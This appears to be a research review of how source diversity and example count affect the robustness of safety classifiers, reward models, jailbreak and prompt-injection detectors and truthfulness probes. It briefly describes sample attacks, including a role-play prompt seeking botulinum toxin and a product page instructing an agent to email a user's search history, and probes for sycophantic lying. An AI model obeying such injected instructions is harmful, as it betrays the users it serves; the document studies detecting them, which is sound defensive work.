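# Source diversity and example count in training safety classifiers and reward models

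## Sources, examples and what it means to generalise

Safety classifiers are models that judge the inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI system, usually a large language model. Developers use them to block dangerous requests, detect attacks and steer training. They learn from labelled examples, which usually come from a handful of datasets, each with its own authors, collection method and labelling rules. A classifier that scores almost perfectly on fresh examples from those datasets often does much worse on data from other sources. Its developers can respond by labelling more examples or by drawing examples from more sources. The evidence on which of these improves robustness more is mixed, partly because most experiments change both at once.

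### Four kinds of classifier

A reward model scores the responses of a language model. Developers usually train it on comparisons between responses. For example, a prompt might ask how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One response suggests cold water and mild detergent, another suggests bleach, and an annotator labels the first as better. The reward model gives the two responses scores s₁ and s₂, and in the most common set-up the probability that the first is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)). Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. Developers then use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs.

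The term "refusal classifier" covers two tools. The first labels requests by whether a model should refuse them, so "How do I make chlorine gas at home?" gets the label "refuse". The second labels responses by whether they are refusals, so "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" gets the label "refusal". Researchers need the second tool to count how often a model declines. Guard models, which overlap with the first tool, are language models fine-tuned to label prompts, responses or whole conversations as safe or unsafe.

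A jailbreak detector flags prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. One prompt labelled "malicious" in the collection that Fomin (2026) assembled for *When Benchmarks Lie* asks the model to imagine two bots, one of which wants to know how to make botulinum toxin. Prompt-injection detectors are similar, but the attacks they flag can be in text the model retrieves. In another example from the collection, an AI agent looks up a product description that contains an instruction to email the user's search history to a stranger.

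An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes a text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For example, a truthfulness probe should output "false" when given the activations produced by "Paris is the capital of Italy". Probes differ from other classifiers in their input, but they can be used for any of the tasks above. Fomin's own jailbreak detectors are probes.

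### What counts as a source

A source is a set of examples with the same authors, collection method, format and labelling rules. It is usually one named dataset. The example count is the number of labelled training items across all sources.

Studies define a source in different ways. Some count each dataset as a source. Others count each attack type, so role-play jailbreaks from three datasets are one source and encoded jailbreaks from the same three are another. In preference data, the natural unit may be the pool of prompts, the pool of annotators, or the model that wrote the responses. A set of 100,000 comparisons can have thousands of annotators but only one response model, and whether it is diverse depends on which of the two will change when the reward model is deployed.

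Dataset names are also an imperfect guide to whether sources differ. Fomin started with 18 datasets but merged Gandalf into Mosscap before testing generalisation, because both came from password-guarding games with identical system prompts. Training on one and testing on the other would have been a very weak test of generalisation.

### Measuring robustness

Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well a classifier works on data from a source, attack type or failure type absent from its training data. Two measures of it recur in this literature.

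AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC requires no threshold, which is convenient in research, but in practice a detector needs one to decide whether to flag a prompt. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to practice. The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector flags only a chosen share of harmless cases, say 1%, and then measures the share of harmful cases it catches. A classifier can have a high AUROC and still have poor recall. For example, if the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only about 50% at a 1% false positive rate.

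Thresholds are even harder to set for new sources. If every prompt in an unfamiliar dataset scores slightly higher than the training data did, the classifier may rank those prompts as well as before, with the same AUROC, but a threshold carried over from training will flag far more harmless prompts than intended.

The choice of test data matters more than the choice of measure. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the examples, divides them into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test set. Every source then appears in both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO), the researcher trains on all sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats for each source. The difference in scores can be large. The AUROC of one of Fomin's probes fell from 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation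 to 0.912 under LODO.

The most likely explanation for such gaps is shortcuts, which are features that predict the label within the training sources but not beyond them. In Fomin's collection, six of the 17 datasets left after the merger contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. For those eleven, any feature that identifies the dataset, such as the layout of an email, also identifies the label. Using such a feature raises a classifier's score under cross-validation, but mostly not under LODO.

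LODO also has weaknesses. AUROC is undefined on a held-out dataset with only one class, so the researcher must report accuracy or recall on it, or pool the held-out predictions from all the rounds, as Fomin also does. LODO alone cannot show whether sources or examples matter more, because leaving out a dataset removes both its examples and the diversity it adds.

### The central confound

Suppose a team trains a jailbreak detector on three datasets of 5,000 prompts each, then adds a fourth of the same size, and recall on an unseen dataset rises from 60% to 70%. The gain could come from greater diversity, but it could also come from the training set growing by a third. The new dataset may be mostly benign and have corrected an imbalance between the classes. It may, like the test set, label as malicious some borderline requests that the first three label as benign. Or its prompts may resemble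 those in the test set, in which case a detector trained on the fourth dataset alone might have done just as well.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, trained an image classifier on one, two, three and six "domains" (sources, in this report's terms) and tested it on a domain it had not been trained on. The generalisation error usually fell as the number of domains rose, although the results fluctuated at random for one target domain and the effect was weak for another. Unless the total number of images is capped, however, a network trained on three domains is also trained on more images than a network trained on one, so the fall may partly reflect the extra images. The six-domain condition mixed the image statistics of pairs of existing domains, which added variety but no data from a new origin. Wang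 and colleagues also defined generalisation error as test error minus training error, and this difference can shrink because a more varied training set is harder to fit, even if performance on the unseen domain does not change.

Separating the effect of source diversity from that of example count requires varying each while holding the other fixed. In one set of runs, the researcher keeps the total at, say, 4,000 examples and divides them equally among 4, 10 or 40 sources. Any gain comes from spreading the same number of examples over more sources. In a second set, the researcher keeps the same 4 sources and increases the number of examples from each from 10 to 100 to 1,000, so any gain comes from volume. Most studies instead add whole datasets one after another, which increases both the number of sources and the number of examples, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

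Results in the grid can depend more on which 4 sources go into the small condition than on the fact that there are 4, so the researcher should draw them at random and repeat the draw many times. Class balance, label definitions and test sources should stay the same in every cell. Resemblance to the test set is harder to hold constant, since 40 sources are more likely than 4 to include one that looks like it. Arguably that is one of the ways diversity works, and balancing will not and should not remove it. It is also useful to report the result for the best single source. If that matches the result for all 40, the breadth of the mixture did little beyond including the right dataset.

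The number of datasets a team has also limits how many sources it can test. A team with 18 datasets cannot fill the column for 40 sources, and splitting one dataset into ten pieces does not produce ten sources.

### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have long dealt with a version of this problem. Twenty interviews in one street provide less information about a country than one interview in each of twenty towns, because neighbours resemble each other. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones.

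Take the simplest possible task, which is to estimate an average, such as the share of all jailbreak prompts that use role-play. Let r be the correlation between two examples from the same source. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper about drawing repeated answers from a language model, derives the case of a single source. The variance of a sum of n yes-or-no outcomes contains n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms, and each covariance is r times as large as a variance. The sum therefore varies 1 + (n − 1)r times as much as it would if the outcomes were independent. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With K independent sources of n examples each, dividing the example count by the design effect gives

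effective sample size = Kn / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0, every example counts in full, whatever its source. If r is 1, additional examples from the same source add nothing, so the effective sample size is K. With r = 0.1, 4 sources of 1,000 examples each are equivalent to about 40 independent examples, while 40 sources of 10 each are equivalent to about 210, with a tenth as many labels.

| Sources (K) | Examples per source (n) | Example count | Effective sample size at r = 0.1 |
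|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 21 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 37 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 211 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 367 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 396 |

As n grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of K/r. At r = 0.1, the ceiling is 40 for the 4 sources and 400 for the 40 sources, and nine examples per source are enough to reach half of it. The ceiling exists because adding examples from the same sources reduces only part of the variance of the estimated average. That part is proportional to (1 − r)/(Kn). The rest is proportional to r/K, and only new sources reduce it.

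Medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment, instead of individual patients, face the same limit. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a quick check. However large the clusters are, the number of clusters per arm must exceed the number of people per arm that a trial of independent individuals would need, multiplied by the correlation within clusters. They apply this to a breastfeeding programme with 20 midwifery teams per arm and a target equivalent to 385 independent women per arm. At a correlation of 0.005, two teams per arm would be enough in principle. At 0.07, the trial would need 27, so 20 teams could not reach the target no matter how many women were recruited. By the same arithmetic, matching 200 independent examples at r = 0.1 takes more than 20 sources.

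The result depends heavily on r, and the right value for safety datasets is an open question. The figure of 0.1 is an illustration, at the top of the range of 0.01 to 0.10 that *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives as typical for teaching programmes and clinical sites. Correlations between machine-learning examples may be much higher. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with a correlation of 0.6, where 600 rows in groups of 20 are worth about 48 independent ones. Because the correlation is seldom known precisely, that guide recommends treating the number of independent groups as the main measure of sample size.

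The penalty can also be negligible. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a platform where people choose between the answers of two language models. Allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt barely changed the uncertainty, because people rarely entered the same prompt twice and almost every vote was the only one on its prompt. Arena is therefore about as diverse as its size suggests if each prompt counts as a source. But if the platform counts as the source, all the votes come from one source, and the check on prompts doesn't measure how much they have in common as a result.

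Safety data do not fully meet the formula's assumptions. The formula applies to estimating an average, but a classifier has to learn which of many features predict the label, and r differs from feature to feature. If every prompt in a dataset has the same layout, r is close to 1 for learning whether layout matters, and 10,000 prompts from that dataset amount to one observation. For the subject matter of the prompts, r may be near 0. A single effective sample size averages over these cases, so it works better as a warning about shortcuts than as a forecast of accuracy. Even in evaluation, where the goal is to estimate an average, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes using the effective sample size in a standard binomial calculation as a first-order heuristic. The same paper points out that benchmark authors generate many prompts from a modest number of templates,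 so examples also cluster within a dataset.

A second assumption is that the sources are independent draws from the same population as the test source. Safety datasets borrow prompts and labelling rules from one another, and where they do, K overstates the number of independent origins. Attackers also look for prompts that existing detectors miss, so a jailbreak technique from next year is hardly a random draw from the population of this year's datasets. The formula does not support any conclusion about such a technique, however large K is. The simple version of the formula also assumes that all sources are the same size. If sizes differ and every example gets the same weight, a few large datasets dominate and the effective sample size falls further.

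### What theory says about the number of sources

Learning theorists study this question as domain generalisation. Their results are about trained classifiers rather than averages, which answers one of the objections to the formula, but the results rest on their own assumptions.

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, extended a 2011 conference paper that set out the basic framework. In this framework, the training distributions are drawn at random from a wider population of distributions, and examples are then drawn from each one. The test distribution comes from the same population. Their method adapts its predictions to the unlabelled test data, and they bound the difference between its average loss in training and its expected loss on a new distribution. In the notation used here, the bound includes terms proportional to 1/√K,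 which more examples per source cannot shrink. Halving these terms takes four times as many sources. Another term falls only as n rises. Much as in the two-part variance above, volume and diversity reduce different errors, and neither can fully replace the other.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, rearranged a similar bound to find how many examples each source must have. The required number falls in proportion to 1/K as the number of sources grows, but only down to a floor, so a thousand sources of one example each would not meet it. This floor usefully corrects the sampling formula, under which spreading a fixed number of examples as thinly as possible is always best when r is above 0. But because the floor is derived from an upper bound, it marks where a guarantee holds, and learning may succeed in practice with far fewer examples per source.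 Zheng's bound for unseen domains also includes a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, which increasing K or n does not by itself remove.

The number of sources needed depends on how much they differ. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that some classifier has tolerable error on every domain, and ask how many randomly drawn domains a learner needs to find one that performs acceptably on almost all the others. If the domains are similar enough, very few are needed, even for a complex class of classifiers. This standard is stricter than low average error because, as they note, an average error of 25% could mean perfect performance on three quarters of domains and total failure on the rest. The difference is important for a jailbreak detector, since an attacker can use only the domains where it fails.

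*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that training on too few sources can fail even with infinitely many examples from each. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method that uses several sources to find features on which the same classifier is best in every source, with the aim of discarding shortcuts. The paper divides features into those whose relation to the label is the same in every source and "environmental" ones whose relation to it varies. In the linear case, with infinitely many examples per source, the method succeeds if the sources outnumber the dimensions of the environmental features. With fewer sources, under mild conditions, there is a solution that relies on environmental features and has a lower training error than the correct one, so better optimisation leads to the wrong solution. For example, if datasets can differ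 along 50 such dimensions, 10 datasets are too few, however large each one is.

In the non-linear case, which is closer to modern networks, even a large number of training sources doesn't guarantee robustness unless they nearly cover the space of possible environments. Without that coverage, a classifier can match the ideal one on almost all the training data and still do far worse than chance on a new source where the environmental features' correlation with the label is reversed. These are worst-case results about arbitrary shifts, and a typical unseen dataset will be less extreme. They still give a reason to doubt that the number of sources alone could predict robustness. Three datasets that differ in the features a classifier might exploit may cover much more of the space than ten that all use the same template, which leave most of it uncovered.

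## Truthfulness probes trained on up to 41 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment that varied both the number of sources and the number of examples. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, they trained activation probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They wanted to know whether a language model has one internal signal of truth that works across tasks, or whether earlier probes had only picked up quirks of their training datasets. Their main model, LLaMA2-7b-chat, is small and old by current standards, so comparisons between the accuracy figures matter more than the figures themselves.

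### Datasets, tasks and test settings

Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets and grouped them into 17 tasks, such as sentiment analysis, paraphrase identification and reading comprehension. Each example is a question or instruction followed by an answer, labeled correct or incorrect. For multiple-choice datasets, they used one of the wrong options as the incorrect answer. When a dataset had only correct answers, they usually asked GPT-4 to write a plausible false one. Their instructions to GPT-4 included a question about which sport the MacRobertson Shield belongs to, with "croquet" as the correct answer and "curling" as the false one.

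The probes were trained on up to 41 datasets covering 14 tasks. They were tested on eight datasets covering three other tasks (short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion). Each dataset supplied up to 800 training examples and 100 validation examples.

The probes were tested on the same eight datasets in three settings. In the cross-task setting, the training data came only from the 14 training tasks. The cross-domain setting added the other datasets from the test task, so a probe tested on the news summaries in XSum also trained on those in CNN/Daily Mail. The in-domain setting added training examples from the test dataset, which removes the shift between training and test sources and gives a rough upper bound on performance in the other two settings.

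### Two linear probes

Let h be the vector of activations at the last token of a text, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Each of the two probes in the study is a vector θ, and it labels an answer correct if θᵀh ≥ 0. The points where θᵀh = 0 form a flat boundary, the "hyperplane" of the paper's title.

The first probe is logistic regression, which chooses the θ that minimises

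−Σ [yᵢ log σ(θᵀhᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θᵀhᵢ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The second is the mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced. It needs no optimisation. It takes the average activations for correct answers and subtracts the average for incorrect ones:

θ = mean(h | y = 1) − mean(h | y = 0).

To build the input h, Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They kept the one or few heads whose probes were most accurate on each dataset's validation examples and joined those heads' outputs into one vector.

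### One dataset against many

They first trained on TruthfulQA alone, a popular benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The table compares the results with those from the larger mixtures. It also includes full fine-tuning, which changes the language model's own weights, and asking the model whether an answer is correct. All figures are average accuracies in per cent, and guessing gives 50.

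| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Fine-tuning | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.28 | 77.08 | 79.50 | 62.96 |
| TruthfulQA | Eight test datasets | 54.44 | 50.71 | 56.51 | 63.31 |
| 14 tasks (cross-task) | Eight test datasets | 69.24 | 70.47 | 77.67 | 64.76 |
| Cross-domain | Eight test datasets | 71.36 | 69.50 | 76.11 | 66.08 |
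| In-domain | Eight test datasets | 79.06 | 71.64 | 85.19 | 68.66 |

The probe trained on TruthfulQA beat the model's own judgement by almost 20 points on TruthfulQA but did about nine points worse than it on other datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar failure across eight language models, where probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Probes trained separately on each of those datasets did find a signal, so the models' activations contained information that the TruthfulQA probes had missed.

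With 41 training datasets, both probes could outperform the model's own judgement on tasks they had not trained on, but the result depended on the model. On Mistral-7b, the mass-mean probe reached 77.11%, almost 13 points above the better baseline. On LLaMA2-13b-chat, it reached 73.88%, barely above the 72.65% from asking the model, and the logistic regression probe fell just short of that baseline.

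Moving from the cross-task to the cross-domain setting, which adds closely related datasets to the training data, raised logistic regression's average accuracy by only two points and slightly lowered that of the other two methods. On XSum, adding CNN/Daily Mail cut the mass-mean probe's accuracy from 75.82% to 67.66%, even though GPT-4 had written the false summaries for both datasets from the same instructions. Adding examples from XSum itself raised logistic regression's accuracy from 65.64% to 90.20%. Much of what separates correct from incorrect summaries in XSum therefore seems specific to that dataset.

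### Separating tasks from examples

The table alone cannot show whether the gain came from more sources or more examples, because the 41 datasets supplied up to 32,800 training examples and TruthfulQA at most 800. Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments relevant to this question.

One experiment increased the number of training tasks up to 14, and average cross-task accuracy generally rose. Adding tasks also added examples, so this result alone can't separate the effect of more sources from that of more examples. The other experiment used all the training datasets and varied the number of examples from each. With 10 examples per dataset, the probes did about as well as with 800.

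In the second experiment, removing almost 99% of the examples left about 410 spread over 41 datasets, and these gave roughly the accuracy of the full mixture. A larger number of examples from TruthfulQA gave little better than chance. This suggests that the rise in accuracy in the first experiment did not come mainly from the extra examples. The effective-sample-size formula supports the same conclusion. If the correlation within datasets is 0.1, 41 datasets of 10 examples are worth about 216 independent examples and 41 datasets of 800 are worth about 405, so using 80 times as many labels less than doubles the effective sample size.

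The two experiments leave many combinations of dataset count and examples per dataset untested. Liu and colleagues did not hold the total number of examples fixed while changing the number of tasks, and they varied the examples per dataset only with all the datasets present. Extra examples might help more when there are only two or three sources.

The figure of 10 also leaves out some of the labels the method used. The researchers describe shrinking only the training sets. They chose attention heads using 100 validation examples per dataset, or 4,100 in all, and tuned two other settings on the test portions of the training tasks. Ten examples per source were enough to fit the final direction once a much larger labelled set had helped choose the attention heads.

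Not every probe would work with so few examples. The mass-mean probe estimates only two averages, which takes few examples. Linear discriminant analysis, a related linear method, must also estimate how every pair of activations varies together, which involves millions of numbers. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on a single source, TriviaQA. On Llama-3.2-3B, going from 20,000 examples to 1.22 million raised AUROC from 0.58 to 0.63 on one unseen dataset and from 0.58 to 0.66 on another, although the choice of layer also changed. All of those examples came from the same 20,000 questions, so adding examples from one source did improve robustness here. The 2024 results are best read as applying to simple probes, and later experiments on safety probes use up to a million labels.

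### What remained uncontrolled

Liu and colleagues describe adding tasks incrementally and do not mention repeating the experiment with the tasks in random orders, so the shape of the curve may depend on which tasks came first. If the early tasks were unlike the test tasks and the later ones were similar, accuracy would have risen even if the number of tasks itself had no effect.

Some of the training data closely resembled the test data. One training task used long-answer versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, in which GPT-4 had rewritten the short answers as full sentences. The test set included the short-answer versions of the same two datasets. Another training dataset, HotpotQA, was so similar in format to the short-answer task that the researchers used its examples as demonstrations for their baselines. A more demanding test would have kept all of these datasets out of training.

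GPT-4 wrote the false answers for four of the eight test datasets and several of the training datasets, so a probe may also have gained accuracy on those four by recognising GPT-4's style. Adding more training datasets built the same way would strengthen this shortcut. But the shortcut can't explain all of the accuracy, because the mass-mean probe also scored 73.06% on Story Cloze and 82.60% on SciQ, whose wrong answers came with the datasets.

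The number 41 probably overstates the diversity of the training data. The datasets in the paper's appendix add up to 49 only if six topics from one collection of true and false statements count as six datasets and the easy and challenge parts of a science exam count as two. Counting each collection once leaves about 35 training sources.

A comparison with the best single source is also missing. TruthfulQA is unusual because its questions are designed to mislead, so a probe trained on it may be a weak baseline. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, made a small version of the right comparison by training probes on one or two datasets and testing them on a third. On Llama2-7B, for example, a probe tested on the exam questions in MMLU had an AUROC of 0.663 after training on RACE, 0.547 after training on SWAG and 0.682 after training on both. Across nine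 such comparisons, training on both datasets gave an AUROC between 0.010 below and 0.019 above that of the better single dataset. Adding a second dataset improved little on the better one, but it protected against choosing the worse one, which is useful when the test data are unknown.

The probes topped out at about 70% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task, well short of what a deployed detector would need, and neither reached 65% on HellaSwag in the cross-task setting. Fine-tuning gained more from diversity. It did worse than the probes with one training task but clearly better with many, reaching 77.67%. A fine-tuned model has far more freedom to fit shortcuts, which could explain why it started out worse and improved more as additional tasks made shortcuts less reliable. However, Liu and colleagues also varied the training schedule, using three passes through the data for mixtures of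 fewer than 14 tasks and one pass for mixtures of more than 14.

### Adding opposite statements

If diversity helps by keeping probes from relying on shortcuts, one well-chosen addition could help as much as many arbitrary ones. Marks and Tegmark trained probes with and without two very small additions. They added versions containing "not" to statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and separately added statements that one number is smaller than another to statements that one number is larger than another. Both additions improved average accuracy on other datasets.

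Their explanation involves two features that a model might represent, truth and the close association between words such as "Beijing" and "China". The two features agree in the plain statements about cities, so a probe can use either. They conflict in the negated statements, because "The city of Beijing is not in China" links two closely associated words but is false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it was 0.85 for the plain statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. A probe trained on both sets gains little from association and has to rely more on truth.

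The negated statements came from the same authors and used the same cities and almost the same template, so they would hardly count as a new source. They also doubled the number of examples, which Marks and Tegmark did not control for. But for the cities, most of the improvement was on another dataset of negated statements, which the shortcut explanation would predict but a general benefit from more examples would not. The numerical case is harder to explain by resemblance to the test data, since the other test datasets look nothing like number comparisons.

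Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the need for negated training examples depends on which layer the probe reads. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained only on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same kind of data handled negation well. Choosing a better layer can therefore replace some of the variety in the training data, although researchers still need some negated examples to find that layer.

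Bhandari and colleagues applied a similar idea within one dataset. They took a language model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each one, and trained a probe to judge whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not infer the label from an answer's length or style. These probes had a higher AUROC than ordinary probes that predicted correctness directly in five of six tests on unseen datasets. On Gemma-2-2b, for example, AUROC on the HaluEval dataset rose from 0.65 to 0.74. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The experiment added no new source, yet the improvement was larger than any that Ha and Vo found from adding a second dataset to the better of two.

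### Whether there is one direction to find

More sources can reveal a general truth signal only if the model has one. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that language models lack such a signal. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly between most other pairs. The angles between probe directions were mostly large, with cosine similarities below 0.5.

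They then trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. In every case, it performed substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset. A more complex probe, which could route different inputs to 16 small networks, did no better than a linear one. They also could not match the seventh dataset's own probe with a weighted sum of the other six datasets' probes.

This result may not contradict the 2024 one, because the two studies made different comparisons. Azizian and colleagues compared a probe trained on the mixture with one trained on the target. The probes of Liu and colleagues also fell short by that standard, since logistic regression scored 69.24% across tasks and 79.06% in-domain. The 2024 result was encouraging because training on many sources improved on training on one, and a mixture could still do that while scoring below the in-domain ceiling. Six sources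 may also be too few, and judging a model's own answers may be harder than judging answers supplied by someone else.

The evidence from angles is weaker than the evidence from transfer. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size used here, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a value of 0.4 indicates a good deal in common. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, identified a further problem. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and two probes can differ greatly along the rest without ever disagreeing about an example. The researchers therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

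wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b),

where wₐ and w_b are the two probes' directions. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test examples. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. It cannot forecast transfer to an unlabelled source, however, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that source.

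### Covering a domain or generalising to it

Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one. They built datasets for five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two types of lying. In sycophantic lying, a model abandons its original answer to a science question because a user who claims to be an expert prefers another. In "expectation-inverted" lying, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie.

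On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five types of truth worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two types of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, far below chance. The labels largely explain this, since the false statements in its training data were the honest ones. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them.

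The last result shows that one linear boundary can fit every domain at once, which is evidence that a shared direction exists. It is much weaker evidence that the probe would work on unseen domains. Ying and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so the combined probe was trained on other examples from the same domains it was tested on. A team that needs to detect sycophantic lying can add sycophantic examples to the training data and expect them to help, but it can't infer from this result whether training on the other domains alone would have been enough.

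Three benchmarks of strategic lying may be closer to a test on unseen data. The paper's summary of probe designs lists only the five types of truth and the two types of lying as training data, which suggests that the combined probe had not trained on the benchmarks. It performed well on them, but only about as well as the best single-domain probe. Combining domains again meant that the researchers did not have to know which one to choose, but it did not clearly improve on the best single domain.

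Probes did poorly when a domain really was missing from training. Those trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic lying in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.74 in the base version, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. A mixture of sources that nearly covers a new kind of falsehood may therefore cover it less well after the model is trained further. Ying and colleagues recommend making training data as diverse as possible, but warn that new types of deception may still escape a broadly trained detector.

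## Safety probes trained on up to a million labels

The truthfulness probes of Liu and colleagues did about as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. The strongest evidence that more examples help comes from much larger training sets. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained activation probes on 32 to a million labels. Error fell along a predictable curve, and on some tasks it kept falling well past 10,000 labels. But they tested each probe only on data built in the same way as its training data, so their curves mainly show how much more labels help when the source stays the same.

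### Why public datasets were unsuitable

Wu and Wei wanted to trace probe performance from very few labels to the point where more labels stop helping, but many of the 26 public safety datasets they tested were unsuitable. On 14 of the 26, they could also score a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. Seven of those 14 were too easy, because the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labels and had little room to improve. Other datasets ran out of labels while performance was still rising, and none of the 14 allowed a training set larger than about 32,000 examples.

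The bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 datasets. A probe that scores high on such a dataset may have learned little beyond the dataset's vocabulary.

### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Wu and Wei built six datasets of more than a million examples each. They used minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label.

| Dataset | What both examples share | What differs |
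|---|---|---|
| Truth | The subject and the sentence template | The answer, which is true or false |
| Sycophancy | The user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | Whether the user's claim is true |
| Policy violation | A user's request, usually with a model's response | The policy clause shown with it, which the content does or does not break |
| General harm | Much of the wording of a request | The words that make it harmful |
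| Jailbreak | One of 261 jailbreak templates or encodings | The request inside |
| Prompt injection | One of 65 injection texts, such as a doctored email or tool output | The request inside |

The facts in the truth dataset come from Wikidata5M, a large public collection, and cover 37 relations such as birthplace and political party. Each false answer is the true answer for some other subject. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with the same sentence about the Marine Corps. The sycophancy dataset reuses only the facts that a small language model judged correctly, so that agreement with a false claim is less likely to reflect a simple lack of knowledge.

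For the general harm dataset, Claude, Anthropic's language model, took requests from 31 public collections, rewrote each as a real person might type it, and added a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible. In one pair, a question about printing passable "twenty pound" notes at home becomes a question about "stage money" notes. A program tracked words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, and later pairs had to use them on the other side. This only partly worked. After a final round of editing, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in about 7,400 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one, out of roughly 520,000.

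The main results cover 20 base models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from five open families. Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on each model. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the final token. The streaming probe, which Anthropic researchers developed for production monitoring, uses activations from every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score in the text. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the streaming probe has 100,352. Wu and Wei trained each probe at ten label counts, with three random draws of the training data, and tested it on 36,000 examples.

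### The two scaling laws

Wu and Wei measure probe error as E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 0.

Their first law describes the lowest error a probe can reach on a given model when labels are plentiful:

E(N) = A · N^(−α).

N is the number of parameters in the monitored model, in billions. A is the error floor for a model with one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the floor falls as models grow. For the streaming probe on the truth dataset, the seven Qwen2.5 models give A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so doubling model size lowers the floor by about 14%.

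The second law adds the number of training labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N).

The error starts at 0.5 and falls towards the floor. The fraction B / (B + D√N) is the share of that drop that remains. It equals one half when D = B/√N, so B is the number of labels a one-billion-parameter model needs to get halfway from 0.5 to the floor. On the truth dataset, B is about 3,400 for Qwen2.5.

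For a model with 7 billion parameters, the error floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.098, which is 0.402 below the starting error of 0.5. With 1,000 labels, the share of that gap remaining is 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × 2.65), or 0.56, so the error is about 0.32. The error falls to 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. Another 900,000 labels would lower it by less than 0.005.

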